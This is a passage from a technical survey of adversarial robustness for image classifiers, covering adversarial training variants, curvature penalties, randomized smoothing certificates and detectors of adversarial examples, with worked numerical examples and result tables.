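A ten-step attack needs ten gradient computations before the one that updates the weights, so training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimate that the extra computation is up to fifty times that of ordinary training.

For a linear classifier, the worst change has an exact formula. The two-pixel image (0.6, 0.7) from the earlier example is 0.086 in the ℓ∞ norm from the boundary of the classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −4. With a budget of 0.1, the worst altered image is (0.5, 0.6), which scores −0.1 and so gets the wrong label. A training step adds c times this altered image to w and c to b. If c = 0.1, the new classifier has w = (3.05, 4.06) and b = −3.9. The altered image now scores 0.06, and the boundary is 0.109 from the original image.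 But the step also moves the boundary towards the other class. For an image of that class at (0.5, 0.5), the distance falls from 0.071 to 0.049.

In deep networks, adversarial training seems to push the boundary only a little past the training budget. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST and attacked them with 20-step PGD. A network trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 had a robust accuracy of 73.0 percent at 0.1 but only 8.4 percent at 0.2. So for about 65 percent of test images, the nearest adversarial examples PGD could find were between 0.1 and 0.2 away. A network trained with a budget of 0.2 had a robust accuracy of 68.2 percent at 0.2. On unaltered images, the two networks scored 86.0 and 84.4 percent, compared with 91.6 percent after ordinary training.

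### When the budget exceeds the distance

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, proved that lowering the worst loss within a fixed budget doesn't always move the boundary farther from an image. Let M(t) be the largest lead that a rival class can gain over the true class when an attacker moves the image by up to t. The boundary distance is the t at which M reaches zero. Suppose the budget is 1 and M(t) = t − 0.5, so the boundary is 0.5 away. A training step that changes M(t) to 0.5t − 0.2 reduces the worst lead within the budget from 0.5 to 0.3, which is progress for adversarial training, but it also reduces the boundary distance from 0.5 to 0.4.

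Reducing the worst lead raises a lower bound on the boundary distance if the budget is smaller than that distance, but only an upper bound if the budget is larger. Ding and colleagues therefore predicted that a large budget would work better if it grew gradually. On CIFAR-10, training with an ℓ∞ budget of 24/255 from the start gave 10.9 percent accuracy on unaltered images, about as good as guessing. Raising the budget from zero over 50 epochs gave 58.4 percent on unaltered images and 41.1 percent under attack at 8/255.

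Their own method, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, gives each image its own budget. It minimises

Σ max(0, d_max − d(x)) + β Σ L(x, y)

where the first sum covers correctly labelled images, the second covers mislabelled ones, d(x) is the boundary distance, and β balances the two. Images farther than d_max from the boundary no longer contribute. To increase d(x), it is enough to lower the loss at the nearest boundary point. MMA training looks for that point by running PGD and then searching along the resulting direction for the place where the label changes.

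The method assumes that PGD finds a point close to the nearest point on the decision boundary. In early experiments, the loss varied so little around each image that PGD became less effective. Ding and colleagues restored some of this variation by adding the ordinary loss on unaltered images.

They measured the ℓ2 distance from 500 CIFAR-10 training images to the decision boundary. The distance was below 0.05 for 37.8 percent of the images after adversarial training with a budget of 2.5, compared with 20.4 percent after MMA training. In the ℓ∞ norm, they combined 320 PGD runs, most of them designed against other networks. An MMA-trained network had a robust accuracy of 47.2 percent at 8/255 and 18.9 percent at 16/255, compared with 46.5 and 12.3 percent for an adversarially trained network with similar ordinary accuracy.

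### Boundary errors and ordinary errors

TRADES, the method proposed in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), starts from an identity:

robust error = ordinary error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the network labels correctly but that lie within ε of the boundary. *THAT* (2021) adapts the idea to many classes but leaves out the condition that the label be correct. Without that condition, the sum would count some mislabelled inputs twice.

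TRADES minimises a smooth stand-in for each part:

L(x, y) + β · max { KL(p(x), p(x + δ)) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ, and β sets the relative weight of the two kinds of error. The geometric assumption is that if the probabilities hardly change within the budget, the boundary must lie outside it. The second term doesn't depend on the true label, so on a mislabelled image it protects the wrong label. *THAT* also objects that with many classes, the near-zero probabilities dominate the divergence, although they hardly matter in practice.

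### Weighting images by attack steps

GAIRAT, from *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020), keeps one budget but gives more weight to images near the boundary. Its loss is

(1/n) Σ ω(κᵢ) · L(x̃ᵢ, yᵢ)

where x̃ᵢ is the attacked version of image i and κᵢ is the smallest number of PGD steps that changes its label. As *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) describes it, the weight ω never increases with κ, the weights average 1, and all of them equal 1 in an initial period.

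The number of PGD steps needed to change an image's label is assumed to be lower when the boundary is closer, but it measures that distance only roughly. With steps of 2/255, an image that changes label at the first step could be anywhere from almost zero to 2/255 away from the boundary. The count also depends on how directly PGD's steps lead towards the boundary.

### Following the boundary as it moves

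Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness*, derived a formula for how fast the boundary approaches or recedes from an image during training. Let φ be the true class's score minus the highest rival score, R the boundary distance and x̂ the nearest boundary point. Then

dR/dt = (∇_θφ · θ′) / ‖∇ₓφ‖, with both gradients taken at x̂

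where θ′ is the rate at which the weights change. The numerator is the rate at which training raises the true class's lead at x̂. The denominator is the steepness of that lead in input space. (For ℓ∞ distances, it is the sum of the gradient's absolute values.) In the two-pixel example, the formula predicts that the boundary moves 0.023 away from the first image and 0.023 towards the second, in agreement with the exact distances.

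They applied it to one step of adversarial training on two partly trained CIFAR-10 networks, one with no robust accuracy and one with 42 percent. Of the images less than 8/255 from the boundary, 28.8 percent ended up closer to it in the first network and 29.4 percent in the second. This shows that updates often move the boundary closer to some of the images they are meant to protect, though one step on one batch doesn't show that those images lose distance over a whole training run.

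Their method, DyART, adds to the ordinary loss a cost for each short distance:

h(R) = exp(−αR)/α if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise

The loss falls fastest where R is smallest, so training reduces it most by moving the boundary away from the closest images. To save computation, DyART measures the distance to a softened boundary that is never farther away than the real one. In a comparison on the first network, among images within 4/255 of the boundary, DyART reduced the share whose distance to the boundary shrank from 29.2 to 15.3 percent.

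On CIFAR-10, Xu and colleagues set α = 3 and r₀ = 16/255. If R is on the same scale as r₀, the slope of h varies by 17 percent between R = 0 and R = r₀, so the formula gives the closest images only slightly more weight. I suspect much of DyART's effect comes from increasing the distances directly and ignoring images beyond r₀.

### The methods under one strong attack

Xu and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 with each of these methods and tested the resulting models on CIFAR-10 with the four attacks in AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy in percent.

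| Method | No attack | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ∞ 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.65 | 71.24 | 53.20 | 16.12 |
| TRADES | 82.92 | 70.68 | 54.28 | 21.59 |
| MMA | 83.22 | 64.42 | 44.02 | 13.78 |
| GAIRAT | 86.59 | 64.64 | 38.16 | 7.55 |
| DyART | 85.55 | 71.73 | 54.69 | 20.79 |

At a budget of 8/255, adversarial training has an ordinary error of 14.35 percent and a boundary error of 32.45 percent. As its identity suggests, TRADES lowers boundary error, by 3.81 points, while raising ordinary error by 2.73 points. DyART leads TRADES by only 0.41 points at that budget, though it also keeps more accuracy on unaltered images.

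MMA lost its advantage over adversarial training in Xu and colleagues' tests, and most of the reversal seems to come from a better-trained baseline. Compared with the original tests, MMA's robust accuracy at 8/255 was about three points lower, while that of adversarial training was almost seven points higher. Xu and colleagues used weight averaging and early stopping, and the training set-ups differed in other ways too. Weak attacks in the original tests are probably not the explanation, because Ding and colleagues also tried a gradient-free attack on 100 images, and it never succeeded where PGD had failed.

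Extra training data raised robust accuracy far more than the choice of objective did. With additional images from a generative model, DyART reached 63.89 percent robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.69 percent accuracy without an attack. The extra images raised robust accuracy by 9.2 points, while replacing adversarial training with DyART raised it by 1.5. The 2023 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined had 71.07 percent robust accuracy at the same budget. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, robust accuracy at 8/255 was only 18.02 percent with DyART and 16.46 percent with adversarial training.

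### Why PGD overrated GAIRAT

GAIRAT's apparent gain disappeared because of the attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) reduced its accuracy from 55 to 44 percent by multiplying the network's logits by a positive constant before running PGD. This doesn't move the decision boundary. It changes only the direction that PGD follows, because the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

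Σ pⱼ (∇fⱼ − ∇f_y), summed over the wrong classes j

where pⱼ is the probability of class j. When a network is unsure, many classes have similar probabilities, and the attack tries to raise all of their scores at once. Multiplying the logits by a large constant puts nearly all the weight on the strongest rival, so the attack heads for one boundary.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) found the same weakness with AutoAttack. GAIRAT resisted the component that follows the gradient of the usual loss but did much worse against the other three. The paper attributes this to gradient masking, in which the gradient of the loss nearly vanishes even though an adversarial example is nearby. Since rescaling the logits was enough to improve PGD, the gradients of the individual scores must still have been informative, but the usual loss combined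 them badly.

### Penalising curvature

Adversarial training also makes the boundary flatter, as Paiton and colleagues measured, and some defences aim for flatness directly. For a small change r, the loss is approximately

ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + g·r + ½ rᵀHr

where g and H are the gradient and the Hessian of the loss at x. Curvature regularisation (CURE) trains on ordinary images but adds a penalty that keeps the last term small. For a CIFAR-10 image, H has 9.4 million entries, far too many to compute at every step. Its effect along a single direction v takes only one extra gradient:

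Hv ≈ (g(x + hv) − g(x)) / h

where h is a small step. The penalty is the squared length of the difference between the two gradients, with v pointing where a one-step attack would go.

Local linearisation penalises the largest gap between the loss and its linear approximation within the budget:

γ = max { |ℓ(x + r) − ℓ(x) − g·r| : ‖r‖ ≤ ε }

No change within an ℓ∞ budget of ε can then raise the loss by more than ε‖g‖₁ + γ, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. A small γ protects the image only if the gradient is also small.

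Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that penalising curvature makes networks about as robust as adversarial training does, with less computation. They conclude that flatness is a general property of robust networks, not just a by-product of adversarial training.

### Whether flatness causes robustness

Curvature does limit how close the boundary can be, if everything else stays the same. Suppose the true class leads its strongest rival by m, the lead's gradient has length G, and its second derivative is at most c in size in every direction. The ℓ2 distance to the boundary with that rival is then at least

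(√(G² + 2cm) − G) / c

For m = G = 1, this guaranteed distance is 0.25 when c = 24 and 0.5 when c = 4, and it rises to 1 as c approaches zero. Doubling the gradient to G = 2 with no curvature reduces the distance from 1 to 0.5, the same effect as raising c from 0 to 4 with G = 1.

Low curvature is not sufficient for robustness. The linear classifier with 3,072 small weights has no curvature, yet its boundary was only 0.016 away in the ℓ∞ norm. Training with curvature penalties did increase robustness, which is evidence that flattening can cause it. But such a penalty may also shrink the gradient, since a loss that hardly changes anywhere also has little curvature. A further danger, seen in the early MMA networks, is that a loss with little slope makes attacks less effective.

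Durgule's measurements suggest that robustness doesn't require a nearly linear loss either. If the loss is close to linear, successive gradients along a PGD attack point the same way. At the first step of an attack with a budget of 0.1, their cosine similarity averaged 0.76 for the network trained with that budget and 0.20 for the one trained with 0.2. But the second network was slightly more robust at 0.1 (75.3 percent against 73.0) and far more robust at 0.2. Unstable gradients also hinder PGD, the only attack Durgule used, so these results may overstate the second network's robustness.

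### Adversarial examples that exist and those that attacks find

An attack gives only an upper bound on the boundary distance. Durgule recorded whole PGD runs to test whether the steps of an attack are more informative than its result. The two adversarially trained networks had similar average losses at the end of the runs, 0.39 and 0.44, but their robust accuracies were 8.4 and 68.2 percent. Durgule concluded that the loss curve is a poor guide to robustness.

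But the losses come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, and those accuracies from attacks with a budget of 0.2. At 0.1, the two networks were almost equally robust, so one would expect similar losses. Durgule found the number of steps to failure more informative. GAIRAT uses the same count for its weights, and the share of images that survive to the last step is the robust accuracy under that one run. The count can't reveal adversarial examples that PGD misses.

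Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, separates two quantities that such tests mix together. One is the smallest change that reaches the boundary, φ(x). The other is the change that a particular attack has made by the time it gets there. An attack sees only a local signal, such as the gradient of the loss, and its path may reduce the remaining distance to the boundary slowly. Under several regularity conditions, Huang proves that

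change made by the attack ≤ (1 + c_gap) · c_p · φ(x) / R

Here R is the lowest rate, per unit of path length, at which the useful parts of the path reduce the remaining distance, c_gap accounts for detours, and c_p relates path length to the chosen measure of change. R depends on the angle between the attack's direction and the best one. If the boundary is flat, distances are Euclidean and the attack moves in a straight line 60 degrees off the perpendicular, then R is cos 60°, or 0.5, and the attack must change the image by twice the true distance to the boundary. If the budget lies between the true distance and twice that distance, the attack fails and the image counts as robust.

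This describes what happened with GAIRAT, where the boundary was close but PGD followed a poor signal. Huang therefore recommends testing with several kinds of attack. But an evaluator can't use the theory to work out how far off a given attack is, because R depends on the true remaining distance, which is unknown. The separation is also imperfect. Huang defines φ(x) as the smallest change over a chosen family of paths and says this family represents the attack mechanism. If the family contains only the paths that PGD takes, φ(x) is just the best result PGD can achieve. It equals the true boundary distance only if the family includes every path.

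## Defences that examine the neighbourhood of an input

Some defences query the network at many points around an input before accepting its label, rather than changing where the boundary lies, as adversarial training does. They assume that a natural image lies well inside its decision region, while an adversarial image lies just across a boundary. If so, classifying random samples around the input should reveal an attack or even recover the correct label. The curvature-based detector and the persistence measurements relied on the same difference between natural and adversarial images.

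### A majority vote inside a box

In *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, Cao and Gong (2017) started with an image of a 0. They used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen label, to make nine adversarial copies, one for each of the other digits. They then drew 10,000 random points from a box around each copy. For most copies, the network labelled the majority of these points 0.

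Their region-based classifier turns this observation into a defence:

1. Take the box of all valid images that differ from the input by at most r in every pixel value.
2. Draw 1,000 random points from the box.
3. Label each point with the ordinary network and output the most common label.

They chose r by raising it in steps of 0.01 until the vote became less accurate than the network alone on held-out natural images, then kept the last value before that. This gave 0.3 for MNIST and 0.02 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy on natural test images stayed at 99.4 percent for MNIST and 90.1 percent for CIFAR-10.

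The table shows results for ℓ2 attacks. Targeted attacks aim for a particular wrong label. The second column gives the share of minimal attacks that also fooled the vote. The last two columns give the average change when the attack was also allowed to go past the boundary, which let it fool the vote on every image.

| Dataset and attack | Minimal attacks that fool the vote (%) | Change to fool the network | Change to fool the vote |
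|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, targeted | 0.2 | 2.01 | 2.65 |
| MNIST, any wrong label | 19 | 1.35 | 1.58 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 2.6 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 16 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The vote stopped most minimal attacks, but it raised the size of the change needed to fool the classifier by only 17 to 73 percent. These figures probably overstate the gain, because the attacks targeted the ordinary network and not the vote. OptMargin, which He and colleagues designed to defeat such votes, needed changes only 38 percent larger than minimal ones on a normally trained CIFAR-10 network.

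### Why the vote restores labels at all

A single flat boundary can't explain why the vote restores labels, because at least half of the samples in a box centred on an adversarial image would have the same wrong label as the image, however large the box.

On MNIST, part of the explanation is that pixel values can't go below 0, so the box isn't centred on the image. The samples for a black pixel run from 0 to 0.3 and average 0.15. If an attacker raises that pixel to 0.2, the samples run from 0 to 0.5 and average 0.25. Averaging shrinks the attacker's change from 0.2 to 0.1, which can restore the right label even for a linear classifier.

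This hardly matters on CIFAR-10, where r is only 0.02 and few pixels are completely dark or bright. The original label can win there only if the boundary bends or other classes take votes from the wrong label. A very slight bend is enough. In the nearly flat cone from the discussion of curvature, only 31 percent of random directions stay among the wrong labels, so the original label wins. This agrees with the negative average curvature near natural images. The gain is small because an image slightly deeper inside such a cone keeps its wrong label.

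### A certified radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used Gaussian noise instead of a box and proved how far an attacker must move an image to change the vote. Their smoothed classifier g outputs the label that a base network f most often gives to x plus noise with standard deviation σ in every value. If f gives the winning label with probability p > 1/2, then g gives that label to every input within an ℓ2 distance of

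R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

The proof looks for the worst base classifier compatible with p. Suppose an attacker adds a change δ to the image. This moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. At a point z, the ratio of the new density to the old one is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )

The ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of δ, and it rises with that distance. The winning label loses the most probability if f assigns it to the points where the ratio is lowest. These points form a half-space with its flat boundary at right angles to δ. The radius follows in three steps:

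- The half-space has probability p under the original noise, so its boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) from x.
- After the attack, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ away, so the label's probability is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
- This exceeds 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified radius is 0.58. With p = 0.9, the radius falls to 0.32.

Half-spaces are also the extreme case in the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, and the radius has the same form as the distance that Ford and colleagues computed for a flat boundary. They used the formula only to estimate how far a network's errors were from an image. The smoothed classifier is guaranteed to have no adversarial examples inside the radius, but the base network may still have some there.

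No larger radius can be certified from p alone, but the true distance can be much larger. For example, suppose σ = 1 and the base classifier outputs "no" between −0.61 and 0.61 on the number line and "yes" everywhere else. At 0, "yes" wins with 54 percent of the vote, so the certified radius is only about 0.1, even though "yes" wins the vote at every point on the line.

### Estimating the probability

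Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from samples. They used 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p with 99.9 percent confidence. They put this bound into the formula, and the procedure abstains if the bound is 1/2 or less. If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the winning label, the bound is about 0.989 and the certified radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.57.

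Sampling also limits the radius on easy images. Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound is α^(1/n), where α is the permitted failure rate. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this bound is 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25. Ten times as many samples would raise the limit only to 1.09.

Certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet on a graphics card of the time. A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer samples, and with 100 samples it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet.

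### What certification costs in accuracy

Ordinary training does not include images this noisy, so Cohen and colleagues trained the base network on images with the same noise. Stronger noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that the smoothed classifier labelled correctly with a certified radius above the stated length.

| σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
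|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 22 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 22 | 14 |

The zeros come from the sampling limit of 3.8σ, so they don't show that attacks of that length succeed. With σ = 0.25 on ImageNet, 49 percent of images had a certified radius above 0.5, and ordinary accuracy was 67 percent. At a radius of 3, the best figure was 12 percent, with ordinary accuracy of 44 percent.

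Work after these 2019 results tried to reduce the loss of accuracy by removing the noise before classification. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) explains that denoised smoothing puts a denoiser in front of an existing classifier, so the classifier needs no training on noisy images. The certificate stays valid because Cohen and colleagues' proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, which can therefore be a denoiser and a network combined.

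The denoiser can be a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise step by step. Denoising starts at the step that corresponds to noise of strength σ. Running all the remaining steps for every noisy copy takes a lot of computation, so a faster version estimates the clean image in a single step.

More denoising does not always help. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tested several such methods on ImageNet with a classifier that is 88.6 percent accurate on clean images. Each additional denoising step added randomness, which lowered clean accuracy. Taking five votes instead of one lowered clean accuracy further but raised certified accuracy, because it made the correct label more probable on easy images. A better denoiser can raise p, but the certified radius still depends on σΦ⁻¹(p).

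### Certificates in many dimensions

A certified ℓ2 radius R also covers every change of up to R/√d per value, where d is the number of input values. For R = 0.58, this is 2.7 brightness steps in a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.4 steps in a 224 by 224 colour photograph, which is smaller than the smallest change an 8-bit file can store. Certifying the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 at p = 0.99 would require a σ of 0.75 for the CIFAR-10 image and 5.2 for the photograph, the latter more than five times the range from black to white.

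*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) shows that this problem also affects a wide class of other distributions that add independent noise to each input value. For p-norms with p above 2, the largest certifiable radius at a fixed noise level shrinks in proportion to 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), where d is the number of input values. For ℓ∞, this is 1/√d. Gaussian noise is essentially as good as any other in this respect.

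Blum, Dick and colleagues proved a similar limit for every noise distribution in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020). For a fixed gap between the two leading classes, noise that certifies an ℓ∞ radius of ε for all base classifiers must have a variance at least of order dε² in 99 percent of the pixels, where d is the input dimension. They conclude that as d grows, the noise eventually obscures the image.

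That conclusion depends on how much information the extra pixels add. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate stronger noise, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes much of it. Averaging each 7 by 7 block of pixels in the photograph with σ = 5.2 gives a 32 by 32 image with σ = 0.75, the same as for CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞ certificate therefore need not get worse as resolution increases.

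The guarantee from randomised smoothing against ℓ∞ perturbations is already weak for images of 32 by 32 pixels. Covering an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 requires a certified ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and Cohen and colleagues certified only 14 percent of CIFAR-10 images even at the smaller radius of 1.5. Adversarially trained networks do much better at this budget, but only against known attacks.

*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that even ℓ2 certificates shrink with dimension. It cites an upper limit for any continuous, symmetric noise:

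R < (5/√d) · Ψ⁻¹( p / (1 − 5·10⁻⁷) )

Here Ψ⁻¹(q) is the length below which a fraction q of the noise vectors fall. For Gaussian noise, that length is about σ√d, so the two factors of √d cancel and the limit is about 5σ in any high dimension. The ℓ2 radius must shrink as the image grows only if the total length of the noise stays fixed.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Detectors only try to recognise an adversarial input, without restoring its label. One approach examines how the distances from the input to its neighbours are distributed. On an m-dimensional surface, the number of points within a distance r grows as rᵐ, so one can infer m from how quickly the count grows. If F(r) is the share of data within r of an input, its local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is the limit of r·F′(r)/F(r) as r approaches zero. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*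 estimates it from the distances r₁, …, r_k to the k nearest neighbours:

LID = −1 / ( (1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ/r_k) )

Distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimate of 1.7. If the input moves 4 units at right angles to the surface that contains those neighbours, the distances become 4.1, 4.5, 5 and 5.7, and the estimate rises to 5.9.

The argument for using LID as a detector is that an attack can change every pixel and so pushes the image off the data manifold. The altered image's neighbours may then come from several classes, which together span more dimensions. Because these neighbours are all natural images, a high estimate reflects how natural images are arranged around the input, not the dimension of the region of wrong labels. In the example, the estimate more than tripled although no such region was involved.

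The detector compares each input with a batch of 100 natural images, usually with k = 20, and computes one estimate from the activations at each layer. A logistic regression then uses these estimates to learn to separate adversarial images from natural and noisy ones. In the first tests, the estimates for adversarial images differed most from the others at the last layer. Inputs near a decision boundary have class scores split between classes at that layer, so the detector may partly have measured closeness to the boundary.

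The usual measure of a detector is AUC, the probability that a random adversarial image gets a higher score than a random harmless one. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the LID detector had an AUC of 99.2 percent on MNIST and 98.9 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.4 and 93.8 percent for the best earlier combination of measures. Against the fast gradient attack on CIFAR-10, LID's AUC was only 82.4 percent. An attack designed to also lower the LID score failed on at least 95.7 percent of images.

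Lu, Chen and Yu soon questioned these results in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* (2018). They varied how confidently the network gave the wrong label and tested images made to fool a different network. LID was ineffective on the images made to fool the other network, and they concluded that it has limited ability to characterise adversarial regions.

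### Why closeness to the boundary is an unreliable sign

Another kind of detector adds noise or a further small perturbation to the input and checks how easily the network's output changes. Cao and Gong's first measurements suggest why this looked promising. Nearly all the points around the natural 0 had the same label as it did, but most of the adversarial copies had a different label from most of the points around them.

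Many detectors later failed against attackers who knew how they worked, as Tramèr (2021) notes in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. Minimal attacks end at the boundary by design, but an attacker can usually move the input further into the region of wrong labels. Tests for closeness to the boundary are therefore weak, because they can miss adversarial inputs that are not minimal.

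Natural images are also close to the boundary, so an attacker doesn't have to move an image far past it to evade tests based on label changes under noise. Suppose an image is 0.1 from a flat boundary. A change of length 0.2 can put the altered image 0.1 beyond the boundary, where noise changes its label exactly as often as it changes the original's. No such test can then distinguish the two.

Cao and Gong's results are similar in size. With one confidence setting for all images, fooling the vote every time required an average change 70 percent larger on MNIST and 100 percent larger on CIFAR-10. Some of the altered digits no longer looked like their original class to people, so the true success rate on MNIST was below 100 percent. The defence achieved Cao and Gong's aim, which was only to make attacks harder without losing accuracy.

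### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr proved that a factor of two separates detection from classification in general. He counts a detector as robust on an image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or rejects the input. From any such detector, one can build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input x′. If it returns a label, output that label.
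2. If it rejects x′, search for any input within ε/2 of x′ that it accepts, and output that input's label.
3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, to x′. The search will find an input that the detector accepts, because x is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x. Any other input that the search finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of x, so the detector gives it the right label.

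The reverse construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier assigns a different label to any point within ε/2 of it. The detector's accuracy on unaltered images falls to the classifier's robust accuracy, because it also rejects natural images that lie close to the boundary.

The parallel squares from the discussion of the data manifold show where the factor of two comes from. They are 2 apart, so a classifier can withstand changes of length 1 at most, because it has to assign the space between them to one class or the other. A detector can reject everything in between and withstand any change shorter than 2.

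Both constructions search all inputs within ε/2, which is intractable for a deep network. The result therefore doesn't provide a practical classifier or prove that good detectors are impossible. But the constructed classifier needs no more training data than the detector. Tramèr argues that data seems to limit robust classifiers more than computation does, so a strong claim about detection should be as surprising as the matching claim about classification.

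He applied this test to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. The LID detector's results on MNIST implied at least 99 percent robust accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 2.1, where the best known classifier had 72 percent. Another detector's results on CIFAR-10 implied 75 percent at a distance of 1.45, where the best had 30 percent. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, so it is more likely that their robustness was overestimated than that a dozen breakthroughs went unnoticed.

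Certified defences fit the factor of two much better, because a weak attack can't inflate their figures. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier had 39 percent robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ distance of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37 percent at 8/255. At twice those distances, the figures were 33 and 32 percent.
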